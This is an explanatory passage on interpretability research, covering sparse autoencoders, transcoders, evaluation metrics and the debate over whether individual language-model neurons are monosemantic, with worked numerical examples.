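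On token 1, JumpReLU removes a latent with a pre-activation of 3 but keeps one at 0.4, because each latent has its own threshold. TopK and BatchTopK can't do this because they rank all latents on one scale.

In the toy model's pentagon, a threshold can remove false readings without lowering the correct one. When only A is active, the bias that removes the neighbours' readings also lowers A's from 1 to 0.69, whereas a threshold of 0.35 removes them and leaves A's at 1. But when A and its neighbour B are both active, the threshold leaves both readings at 1.31, while the bias would lower them to the correct value of 1.

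It is not clear which rule is best. Gao and colleagues found that TopK did best overall in a comparison that included a rule with learned thresholds, but McDougall and colleagues describe JumpReLU as slightly better than the alternatives. Barez and colleagues point out that such studies use different models and baselines. They add that better reconstruction and sparsity scores don't reliably lead to better results in applications.

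### One latent for two features

The objective rewards short descriptions, which may not match the features the model stores. Suppose a model represents feature A as (1, 0) and feature B as (0, 1), and both are present in the activation vector (0.9, 0.8). The dictionary contains both directions and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), also of length 1.

The two axis latents rebuild the vector exactly. The diagonal latent alone does best at an activation of 1.20, the dot product of its direction with the vector. This gives a reconstruction of (0.85, 0.85), which is off by 0.05 in each coordinate. The distance from the true vector is about 0.07, and the squared error is 0.005. A mixed solution uses the diagonal latent for the 0.8 that the coordinates share and the first axis latent for the remaining 0.1.

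| Active latents | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss with an L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Loss with a penalty on the count, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.9, B at 0.8 | 0 | 1.70 | 0.170 | 0.200 |
| Diagonal at 1.20 | 0.005 | 1.20 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| Diagonal at 1.13, A at 0.1 | 0 | 1.23 | 0.123 | 0.200 |

The L1 loss is lowest for the mixed solution and highest for the solution with one latent for each feature. Shrinkage would lower the activations slightly but not change this ranking. Under the penalty on the count, the diagonal alone has the lowest loss, and the solution with one latent for each feature is tied for the highest. The diagonal would also have the lowest loss under TopK with $k = 1$, because either axis latent alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.64. With $k = 2$, both exact solutions have zero loss, so TopK does not favour either.

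If A and B always occur together at similar strengths, the SAE can lower its loss by representing both with one latent. Someone who inspected that latent would see a single concept, even though the model has two.

If A and B also occur separately, a larger dictionary can hold latents for A, B, and the diagonal. Suppose both features are either 0 or 1. When they occur together, the A and B latents have a total activation of 2 and the diagonal latent only 1.41, so adding the diagonal reduces the penalty. A ReLU encoder can select the right latent if the A latent computes $x_1 - x_2$, the B latent computes $x_2 - x_1$, and the diagonal latent computes $1.41\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Exactly one of the three is then active whenever either feature is present. The A latent would look like a detector for A that strangely stays inactive whenever B is also present.

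Frequent combinations might themselves be features if later layers process them as units. The loss doesn't measure whether they do, because it depends only on the activation vectors.

### Measuring sparsity and accuracy

Researchers usually describe an SAE by two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained, FVU, compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

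$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and predicting the average activation every time gives 1. FVU varies widely even within one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses residual-stream SAEs with an L0 near 100 and reports an FVU of 0.06 at layer 0 and 0.53 at layer 22.

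Neither number means much without the other, since allowing more active latents generally lowers the error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to SAEs of many sizes trained on GPT-4, in which $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ the number active:

$$\mathrm{error} = e^{-0.50\, +\, 0.26\ln k\, -\, 0.017\ln n\, -\, 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32\, -\, 0.085\ln k}$$

The error here is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. For 131,072 latents with 32 active, the formula gives an error of about 0.42. Increasing the dictionary to 16.8 million latents lowers the error to 0.30, and then allowing 128 active latents instead of 32 lowers it to 0.23.

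The last term doesn't contain $n$, so with 32 active latents the predicted error never falls below 0.20. That can't be true for every width because, as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely large dictionary could contain a latent for every possible activation vector and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent. Such a dictionary would have the best possible scores for sparsity and accuracy but would reveal no structure.

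Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would identify good SAEs and didn't find one. Among other measures, they tried the total information needed to describe the data, but some SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token scored better than sparser ones. They instead relied on several indicators, including their own judgement of whether the latents made sense.

### Dead latents

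Many latents stop activating during training and never start again. A latent that is zero on every input doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the loss provides no gradient to improve it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. When they took no countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died.

Bricken and colleagues periodically revived dead latents by pointing them toward activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues instead initialized each latent's encoder direction as a copy of its decoder direction, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the reconstruction error left by the active ones. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

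A latent can also activate occasionally without being interpretable. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that were active on roughly one token in 10 million. Almost none were interpretable, and the researchers concluded that the cluster was probably a by-product of SAE training and not a property of the language model.

### Transcoders

An SAE rebuilds the same vector that it receives. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. With $x$ now standing for that input and $y$ for the output, as in the description of the MLP earlier, its equations are

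$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,f + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is one of the activation rules above, and training minimises $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$ while keeping $f$ sparse. This produces a wider MLP with few active units, which researchers can use in place of the original.

An SAE trained on $y$ might show that the output contains a direction for French text, but it wouldn't show what in the input made the MLP add it. A transcoder latent's encoder direction is in the input space, so one can see directly what activates the latent. Transcoders also make it easier to trace a computation through several layers. Each latent adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and the dot product of that direction with a later latent's encoder direction measures how strongly the first latent directly affects the second. McDougall and colleagues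 note that these direct connections are linear as long as the attention patterns stay fixed.

Transcoders have two common extensions. A skip transcoder adds a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ for the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, and the latents account for the rest. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This design needs a separate set of decoder directions for every pair of layers, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the model's depth.

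A transcoder can predict the MLP's output well while computing it differently. Low error shows that the two functions are similar on the text used for testing, but it doesn't show that the MLP's neurons carry out the steps that the latents represent.

### Dictionary sizes

Dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 latents, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 most closely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest had 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were alive, according to Gao and colleagues. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 followed that year.

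Those models are closed, so outside researchers rely on SAEs for open-weight models. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and Barez and colleagues list it and its predecessor as the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2 covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs of two widths, about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. At four selected layers of each model, the residual-stream SAEs come in four widths, up to about a million latents.

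The trainers chose these widths before training. At one selected layer, they fitted dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents to the same activation vectors, and at most one of these widths can match the number of features in the model. The smallest Gemma model has the same set of widths as the largest, which has 100 times as many parameters. The trainers also chose the sparsity levels, with targets of 10, 50 or 150 active latents per token at the selected layers of every model. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people who want to find features related to a model's behaviour, but this is advice about which settings are useful, not an estimate of how many features the model has.

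Bricken and colleagues found that the number of live latents kept growing as they trained larger dictionaries, even for a single layer of 512 neurons, and that the larger dictionaries contained rarer latents. They took this as a sign that they hadn't yet found all the model's features. Some of the additional latents may well be new features, but the count could keep rising without any. In the diagonal example, three latents were useful for a model with two features, and Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score well while it splits one feature among several latents.

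## Whether latents have clearer meanings than neurons

Researchers adopted SAEs mainly because they could understand the latents but not the neurons. In comparisons published in 2023 and 2024, latents were much easier to understand than neurons. On 15 October 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons are understandable too, and that researchers, himself included, had misread them. The disagreement is partly about what it takes for a unit (a neuron or a latent) to have a clear meaning.

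### How researchers measure meaning

The simplest way to interpret a unit is to collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they share. This can mislead, because the strongest activations may all come from one feature while the weaker ones come from several others, as with some neurons in the toy model. A more careful method is to sample texts from the unit's whole activation range, but this takes longer, and a person still has to decide whether the samples belong together. It may also give too much weight to weak activations, which add less to the residual stream.

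A third method tests how well a written explanation predicts a unit's activations. One language model reads texts marked with the unit's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "words about poetry". Another model, the simulator, uses the explanation to predict how active the unit is on each token of new texts, without seeing the real activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

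A good score doesn't mean that a unit has one meaning. The table shows two invented units on six tokens each.

| Unit and explanation | Real activations | Guesses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to poetry and, more weakly, to dice; the explanation mentions only poetry | 10, 10, 6, 6, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 |
| Responds only to poetry, but mostly weakly; the explanation is correct | 10, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0.43 |

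The first unit scores almost twice as high as the second unit, even though it has two meanings and its explanation misses one of them. It could score close to 1 with the explanation "poetry or dice". The correlation measures how well a particular explainer and simulator can predict the activations.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed tests that take less compute. In detection, a judge model uses the explanation to predict whether the unit is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the unit is active on those tokens.

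The result of a detection test depends heavily on which passages are chosen as examples where the unit is inactive. Suppose a neuron responds only to "Colorado" and the explanation is "US states". Half the test passages mention Colorado and the other half are random text, of which perhaps 2% mention another state. The judge is then right on 99% of passages, although the explanation is much too broad. If the second half all mentioned other states instead, the judge would be right on only 50%.

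All of these methods measure what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the model's output. A high score doesn't show that the model learned the concept in training, because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also produce latents that score well.

### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the simulation test in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 explain and simulate all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. On a mixture of strongly activating and random texts, about 5,200 neurons (1.7%) had a correlation above 0.7 between simulated and actual activations. At a correlation of 0.7, the simulation accounts for roughly half the variance. This measure gave higher scores than their others. A low score doesn't show whether the neuron had no simple meaning or GPT-4 failed to find or apply its meaning.

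The same researchers also scored directions that don't line up with neurons. In one layer, neurons were easier to explain than random directions, with average scores of 0.15 and 0.06. The researchers then repeatedly adjusted the random directions to make them easier to explain, and their average rose to 0.72. This suggested that the most understandable directions don't line up with neurons, though optimizing for a score naturally raises it.

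Bricken and colleagues compared latents with the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. One rater gave a score out of 14 to each of 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons. The score reflected how confident the rater was in an interpretation, how consistent and specific it was, and how well it matched the tokens that the unit promoted. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis, and the median latent scored 12. Latents also scored higher in an automated test that used a language model in place of the rater.

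One latent in that study responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who reads only neurons would therefore have to combine several to detect Arabic.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the OpenAI test to the residual streams of two small Pythia models. Their latents scored higher than random directions, directions from standard statistical methods, and the stream's coordinates. But those coordinates are not neurons, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether latents have clearer meanings than neurons.

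Templeton and colleagues extended the comparison to Claude 3 Sonnet. They had a language model explain randomly selected latents and MLP neurons, and the latents again scored significantly higher. They also found that the neuron that best matched a latent had almost no resemblance to it in content.

Paulo and colleagues ran the test that was fairest to neurons. On each token, they kept only the most active neurons and set the rest to zero, so that weak activations couldn't count against the neurons. The latents were still much easier to explain than the neurons.

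These results agree with each other, and the last one is hard to dismiss as an effect of weak activations. Part of the gap may come from the size of the dictionary. When there are many times more latents than neurons, each latent can have a narrower function, which is easier to describe. "Arabic script" is a simpler label than "several non-English languages", although the neuron with the second label might still have a single, broader function.

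### The two sides of a neuron

Early work mostly described a neuron's positive activations. In a gated MLP, negative activations can be just as large, and they subtract the neuron's output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. There is no reason to expect the texts that cause positive activations to have much in common with those that cause negative ones.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), at the research lab Transluce, therefore treated the two sides of each neuron as separate units in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described all 917,504 sides in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each side, a language model wrote several candidate descriptions, and the researchers kept the one that best helped a simulator predict the activations. Cammarata also counts sides, which he calls poles.

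Even separate descriptions of a neuron's positive and negative activations can miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from layer 28 of the same model. One neuron makes the model more likely to output "John" in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The Transluce description doesn't mention John. The neuron has activations of both signs, but the gate is open only for the negative ones. When the activation is positive, the gate value is negative, and the SiLU shrinks the up value to at most 0.28 of its size. Someone who focused on the positive activations would therefore be studying ones that the gate has mostly suppressed.

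This neuron responds to both hacking tools and scripture, which looks like textbook polysemanticity, but it has a single function if we go by its output. Shone and Dunlap sampled cases in which neurons contributed to an output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of them or fewer. This is a more lenient standard than having one function overall, because a neuron could serve different purposes in different texts without ever adding two concepts at once.

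A neuron that detects a single word can look as if it responds to a mixture of concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) discuss neurons that are active for both "lender" and "riverside". Under standard metrics, this counts as superposition, but both are meanings of "bank", and a neuron that detects that word would respond to both. Whether "bank" is one concept or two depends on whether we count word forms or meanings, and a language model has to keep track of both.

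### The cat and car neuron

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it. Cammarata revised the essay about the V shape on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

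The neuron's response to the pool table is better evidence than the label itself, since "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect that response. But a pure V-shape detector would respond equally to all V shapes of the same size and sharpness, whatever they belonged to, and would not respond to cats and cars in poses without one. If a cat's face still activates the neuron more than a flame with the same outline, the neuron responds to the animal as well as the shape. Any label also has to account for the response to cat legs.

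*Zoom In* gave a second influential example, in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next. The researchers took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way.

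He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. He could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer, but he estimates that 99–100% are easy to interpret in the retrained version, which had the same size and training data. Since the changes didn't make the features any less rare, this result undercuts the argument that InceptionV1's deeper layers have more polysemantic neurons because their features are rarer. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller versions represented broader categories, such as all cars instead of different kinds of car, and didn't combine unrelated things. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues did combine unrelated features, but all its features were independent, so there were no broader categories for its neurons to represent.

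Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something closely related, then to something related to that. One neuron started with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call them unrelated.

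In recursive generalization, a neuron responds to several features because they are related, so the grouping shows something about how the network organises concepts. This differs from superposition, where features share a neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, and the grouping carries almost no information. In both cases, someone who sees only that the neuron is active doesn't know which of its triggers is present.

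### Comparing 1.7%, 70% and 90%

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of neuron sides have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2–4%. He found similar results in other models, including some with a trillion parameters or more, such as Kimi K3. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study. Hindustan Times reports that he used current AI tools and judged about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons to have just one main meaning.

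The 1.7% and 70% figures come from the same model but measure different things, so they aren't a before and after. The first is the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict with a correlation above 0.7, and the second is the share that seem to have one main meaning. A neuron for poetry and dice could count toward the first figure, with the explanation "poetry or dice", but not the second. The reverse could happen with a neuron that has one clear meaning but very uneven activations, as in the table of invented units. Chance can't explain the difference, since a sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. Better tools have probably raised the number of neurons that researchers can explain, but the size of the increase can't be worked out from these figures. In *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, thezvi points out that the jump from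 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison either.

The 90% figure also counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. If 90% of sides have one main job, and the two sides of a neuron are independent in this respect, then only about 81% of neurons have one main job on each side, and those two jobs could still be different. This matters less for GPT-2 XL, where the activation function never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron effectively has only a positive side.

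Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on where one sets the thresholds. Including weaker activations tends to add related topics. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some apparent second jobs came from a flaw in his tool, which considered only the text before a token. Several of the Titanic neuron's activations that had seemed unrelated were on tokens followed by the word "boat". In the sets he has examined more closely, he estimates from small samples that around 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker property than having one job, since a neuron with two related jobs is not an arbitrary mixture either.

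IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The two researchers could agree on every activation of the Titanic neuron and still disagree about whether it has a single meaning.

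The percentages also cover only neurons. They suggest that neurons are much easier to understand than the earlier studies indicated, but they don't show that latents are harder to understand than neurons. Showing that would require testing both in the same way, as sorting tests on Gemma 3 do.

### Predicting neurons from descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of what counts as a single concept in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion that Goodfire published on 10 November. For each of a neuron's strong activations, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result. They then group activations with similar causes and uses into modes. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

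The researchers then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then substituted activations simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

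The second and third tests are more demanding. The 95% figure has the same weakness as the Colorado example, because a description that is far too broad can still separate activating passages from random ones. The figure would also mean less in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right on 95% of passages of each kind. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would identify 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also flag almost 5,000 that don't.

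One argument for describing only strong activations is that weak ones have little effect on the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues found evidence for this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

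inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. As models grew, they needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear description, nobody could read that many for a single token. The figure for Goodfire's own model also rises to about 18% if one includes the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

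The same post gives a reason to doubt how specific the neurons are. In mixture-of-experts models, neurons look unusually selective on the tokens the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The test did not include Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it handles. A separate labelling study of the 90% claim is still to come.

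Descriptions also depend on the texts used to produce them. Shone and Dunlap cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) connects this to one purpose of interpretability research, which is to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. A neuron can have one mode in ordinary text and another that appears only in unusual text. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a smaller sample might have missed.

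### One broad concept or several

People can usually find one label for a set of examples if they want to. Colorado and tornadoes could belong together because Colorado has tornadoes, or because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". Either label needs to be tested on new examples. A neuron that detects the ending should also respond to "avocado" and "desperado", and one that detects places with tornadoes should respond to Kansas. If the neuron responds to none of these, "Colorado and, rarely, tornadoes" is the better description, even though it is a list.

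In general, a concept, unlike a list, covers cases beyond those that suggested it. A comment on *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical unit that tracks entropy, a physical measure of disorder. The unit becomes more active when a system is warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. Someone studying it who had never heard of entropy would call it polysemantic, but someone who knew the concept could predict that the unit would also respond to melting ice.

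Cammarata found a similar case in a frontier language model, where a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" was also active on web addresses in base64 and on some Bengali. The addresses he decoded contained words with "pr", and the translated Bengali fitted the same pattern. This is good evidence for a single concept, because the decoding follows fixed rules and could easily have produced something else. The interpretation of the V shape is less constrained. Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that he saw the shape in about five seconds, which could mean that the pattern is obvious or that such patterns are easy to find.

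To measure how easily an explainer finds one main job where there are two, a control could mix the activating texts of two unrelated neurons, present them as one neuron's, and record how often the explainer reports one main job. Suppose the explainer accepts every unit that really has one job, but also accepts half of the mixtures. If it then reported one main job for 90% of the units in an audit, the true share would be 80%. If it accepted 80% of the mixtures, the true share would be only 50%. The same control would work for latents, whose explainers have just as much freedom in interpreting the texts.

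Some labels also describe more complicated things than others. According to thezvi's excerpts from the essay, one neuron tracks "a sense of righteousness" when a bargain purchase works better than an expensive alternative. This is a single concept only because one phrase can describe it, and a longer phrase could combine almost any set of things. Scoring descriptions by accuracy alone rewards such phrases, so a fair comparison between neurons and latents would have to limit the length of descriptions or penalize longer ones.

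How the model uses a neuron is evidence of whether the neuron has a single meaning, and this evidence doesn't depend on which concepts people have words for. If later neurons respond to its activation in the same way whether a cat or a car caused it, the network is treating cats and cars as one category. If they combine it with other neurons to tell cats from cars, the activation alone is ambiguous for the network too. Cammarata argues that a neuron with a few meanings probably isn't a problem for the network, because the network treats those meanings as similar. Hindustan Times paraphrases Nanda as worrying that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee even when single neurons make sense. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

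## How latent directions lie relative to neurons and to one another

The decoder directions of trained SAE latents are neither mostly aligned with single neurons nor random. If most were aligned with single neurons, the SAE would mainly rediscover the neurons. Once each latent had a description, there would be nothing more to learn about the dictionary if the directions were random. Some of the structure in trained dictionaries may come from the text or from SAE training rather than from the language model.

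### How many neurons a latent uses

Decoder directions have length 1, so the squared coordinates of each direction add up to 1. In an SAE trained on the neuron activations $h$, each squared coordinate is one neuron's share of the direction. If a latent copies one neuron, that neuron's share is 100%.

Neel Nanda computed these shares in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), which repeated the study by Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model. The model had 2,048 neurons, and the dictionary had 16,384 latents. He set aside the roughly 60% of latents that were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of the rest, 3.9% depended on one neuron, meaning that the neuron's share was above 35% and the next nine shares totaled less than 10%. Another 92.1% were spread across many neurons, with the ten largest shares totaling less than 35%. The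 remaining 4.0% depended on a few neurons.

The table applies these rules to four invented directions over 2,048 neurons. Any part of a direction not described in the first column is spread randomly over the other neurons.

| Direction | Largest share | Next nine shares | Excess kurtosis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron with 90% | 90% | under 1% | 1,656 | One neuron |
| Ten neurons with 8% each | 8% | 72% | 128 | A few neurons |
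| Ten neurons with 3% each | 3% | 27% | 17 | Spread out |
| Random | about 0.6% | about 4% | 0 | Spread out |

Nanda also measured excess kurtosis and found that it was clearly higher for almost all latents than for random directions, and reached 1,700 for a few. So although most latents are spread out by his definition, many must still favour some neurons, as the direction in the third row does.

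He had expected more latents to depend on few neurons, because only a few neurons are active on any one input. He couldn't rule out that the model's own features use few neurons and SAE training adds noise to them. The SAE also has to reconstruct activity that doesn't affect the model's output. The down projection turns 2,048 activations into 512 numbers, so three quarters of the dimensions of $h$ have no effect. A significant part of each decoder direction lay in these dimensions, where it changes the neuron shares but not the latent's effect.

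A reader of the post suggested an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. The experiment would add a penalty that favours sparse weights and check whether the SAE can still reconstruct the activations as accurately with as few active latents. If it could, the spread would be a result of how people train SAEs. Nanda had not tried this.

### Correlations with single neurons

The coordinates of the residual stream aren't neurons, so researchers compare activations instead of directions for residual-stream SAEs. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of latents from their dictionary of about a million and computed the correlation between each latent's activations and those of every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They concluded that the vast majority of latents have no strongly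 correlated neuron.

The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* calls the same correlations "remarkably high". A reply below the post points out that the other 18% of latents must have correlations above 0.3, which is about 190,000 latents if the sample is representative. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a strong correlation. At 0.3, a neuron accounts for only 9% of the variance in a latent's activations, but the correlation is still much higher than one would expect between unrelated units.

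Low correlations can also occur when a neuron is broader than a latent. Suppose a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is active on one token in 10,000, and a neuron for all bridges is active on 20 in 10,000, including every token on which the latent is active. If each is treated as either on or off, their correlation is only 0.22. This can't be the whole explanation, since Templeton and colleagues saw almost no resemblance in content between latents and their best-matching neurons. A useful control would repeat the search with random combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. If the combinations matched the latents equally well, the neurons' axes would have no special relation to the latents.

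### How close latents are to each other

In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.012. In a dictionary of 32,768 random directions, even a given latent's closest neighbour would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with it.

Another reader of Nanda's post made this comparison for Nanda's SAE, whose decoder directions have 2,048 dimensions. The cosines between random directions would have a variance of 0.0005. Among the latents that were active often enough to be included, the variance was 0.002, and the difference remained after the reader left out latents that depend on few neurons. Nanda guessed that numbers this small might not mean much. However, a small average over all pairs doesn't rule out groups of latents that lie close together. The variance would also be about 0.002 if one pair in 250 had a cosine of 0.6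 and the rest were random. Each latent would then have about 26 close neighbours on average.

Templeton and colleagues examined which latents lie near one another. Near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, they found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Around a latent for immunology, they found separate groups of latents for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, along with a distant group for legal immunity.

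These neighbourhoods can be more crowded in larger dictionaries. One latent for San Francisco in the dictionary of 1 million latents corresponded to two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in that of 34 million. The language model was the same each time, so the number of San Francisco latents depends on the dictionary, but the region where they lie could be a property of the model.

### Parallelograms

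Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure in Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, and its public SAEs. At the smallest scale, they searched for parallelograms. In a well-known example from older word-embedding models, which assign one vector to each word, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. Such a shape would mean that the model represents the change from male to female by adding a fixed vector. If the steps are parallel but differ in length, the four points form a trapezoid.

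The researchers computed the difference between every pair of SAE latents' decoder directions and grouped similar differences together, but found mostly noise. They then tried the model's own activation vectors for word pairs with known relations, such as countries and their capitals, in an early layer, where many latents stand for single tokens. These pairs didn't form good parallelograms either, mainly because word length accounted for the largest share of the variation between differences.

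For example, suppose the step from a country to its capital always adds 5 along one direction, and another direction measures word length. The step from "Austria" to "Vienna" is (5, −1), because "Vienna" has one letter fewer. The step from "Switzerland" to "Bern" is (5, −7). The cosine similarity between these steps is 0.73, but without the length coordinate they are identical.

Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to remove such distractions. This method finds the dimensions in which steps for different relations are far apart and steps for the same relation are close together. The parallelograms and trapezoids were much clearer in those dimensions. But the method is fitted using the relation label of each pair, and with enough dimensions it can separate even arbitrary groups. The evidence would be stronger if the parallelograms also appeared for word pairs left out of the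 fitting, and if they disappeared when the labels were shuffled. The result also concerns the model's activation vectors, so it doesn't show that SAE latents form parallelograms.

### Lobes of latents that occur together

At a larger scale, Li and colleagues asked whether latents that are active in the same texts have similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream at layer 12, and ran the model on 50,000 documents. For every block of 256 tokens, they recorded which latents had an activation above 1. They then measured how often two latents occurred together, most successfully with the phi coefficient:

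$$\varphi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\bullet}\,n_{0\bullet}\,n_{\bullet 1}\,n_{\bullet 0}}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both latents are active, $n_{10}$ the number in which only the first is active, and so on. A dot in a subscript means that the latent in that position can be either active or inactive. If two latents are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, we would expect both to be active in 10 blocks by chance, which gives a $\varphi$ of 0. If both are active in 60 blocks, $\varphi$ is 0.56.

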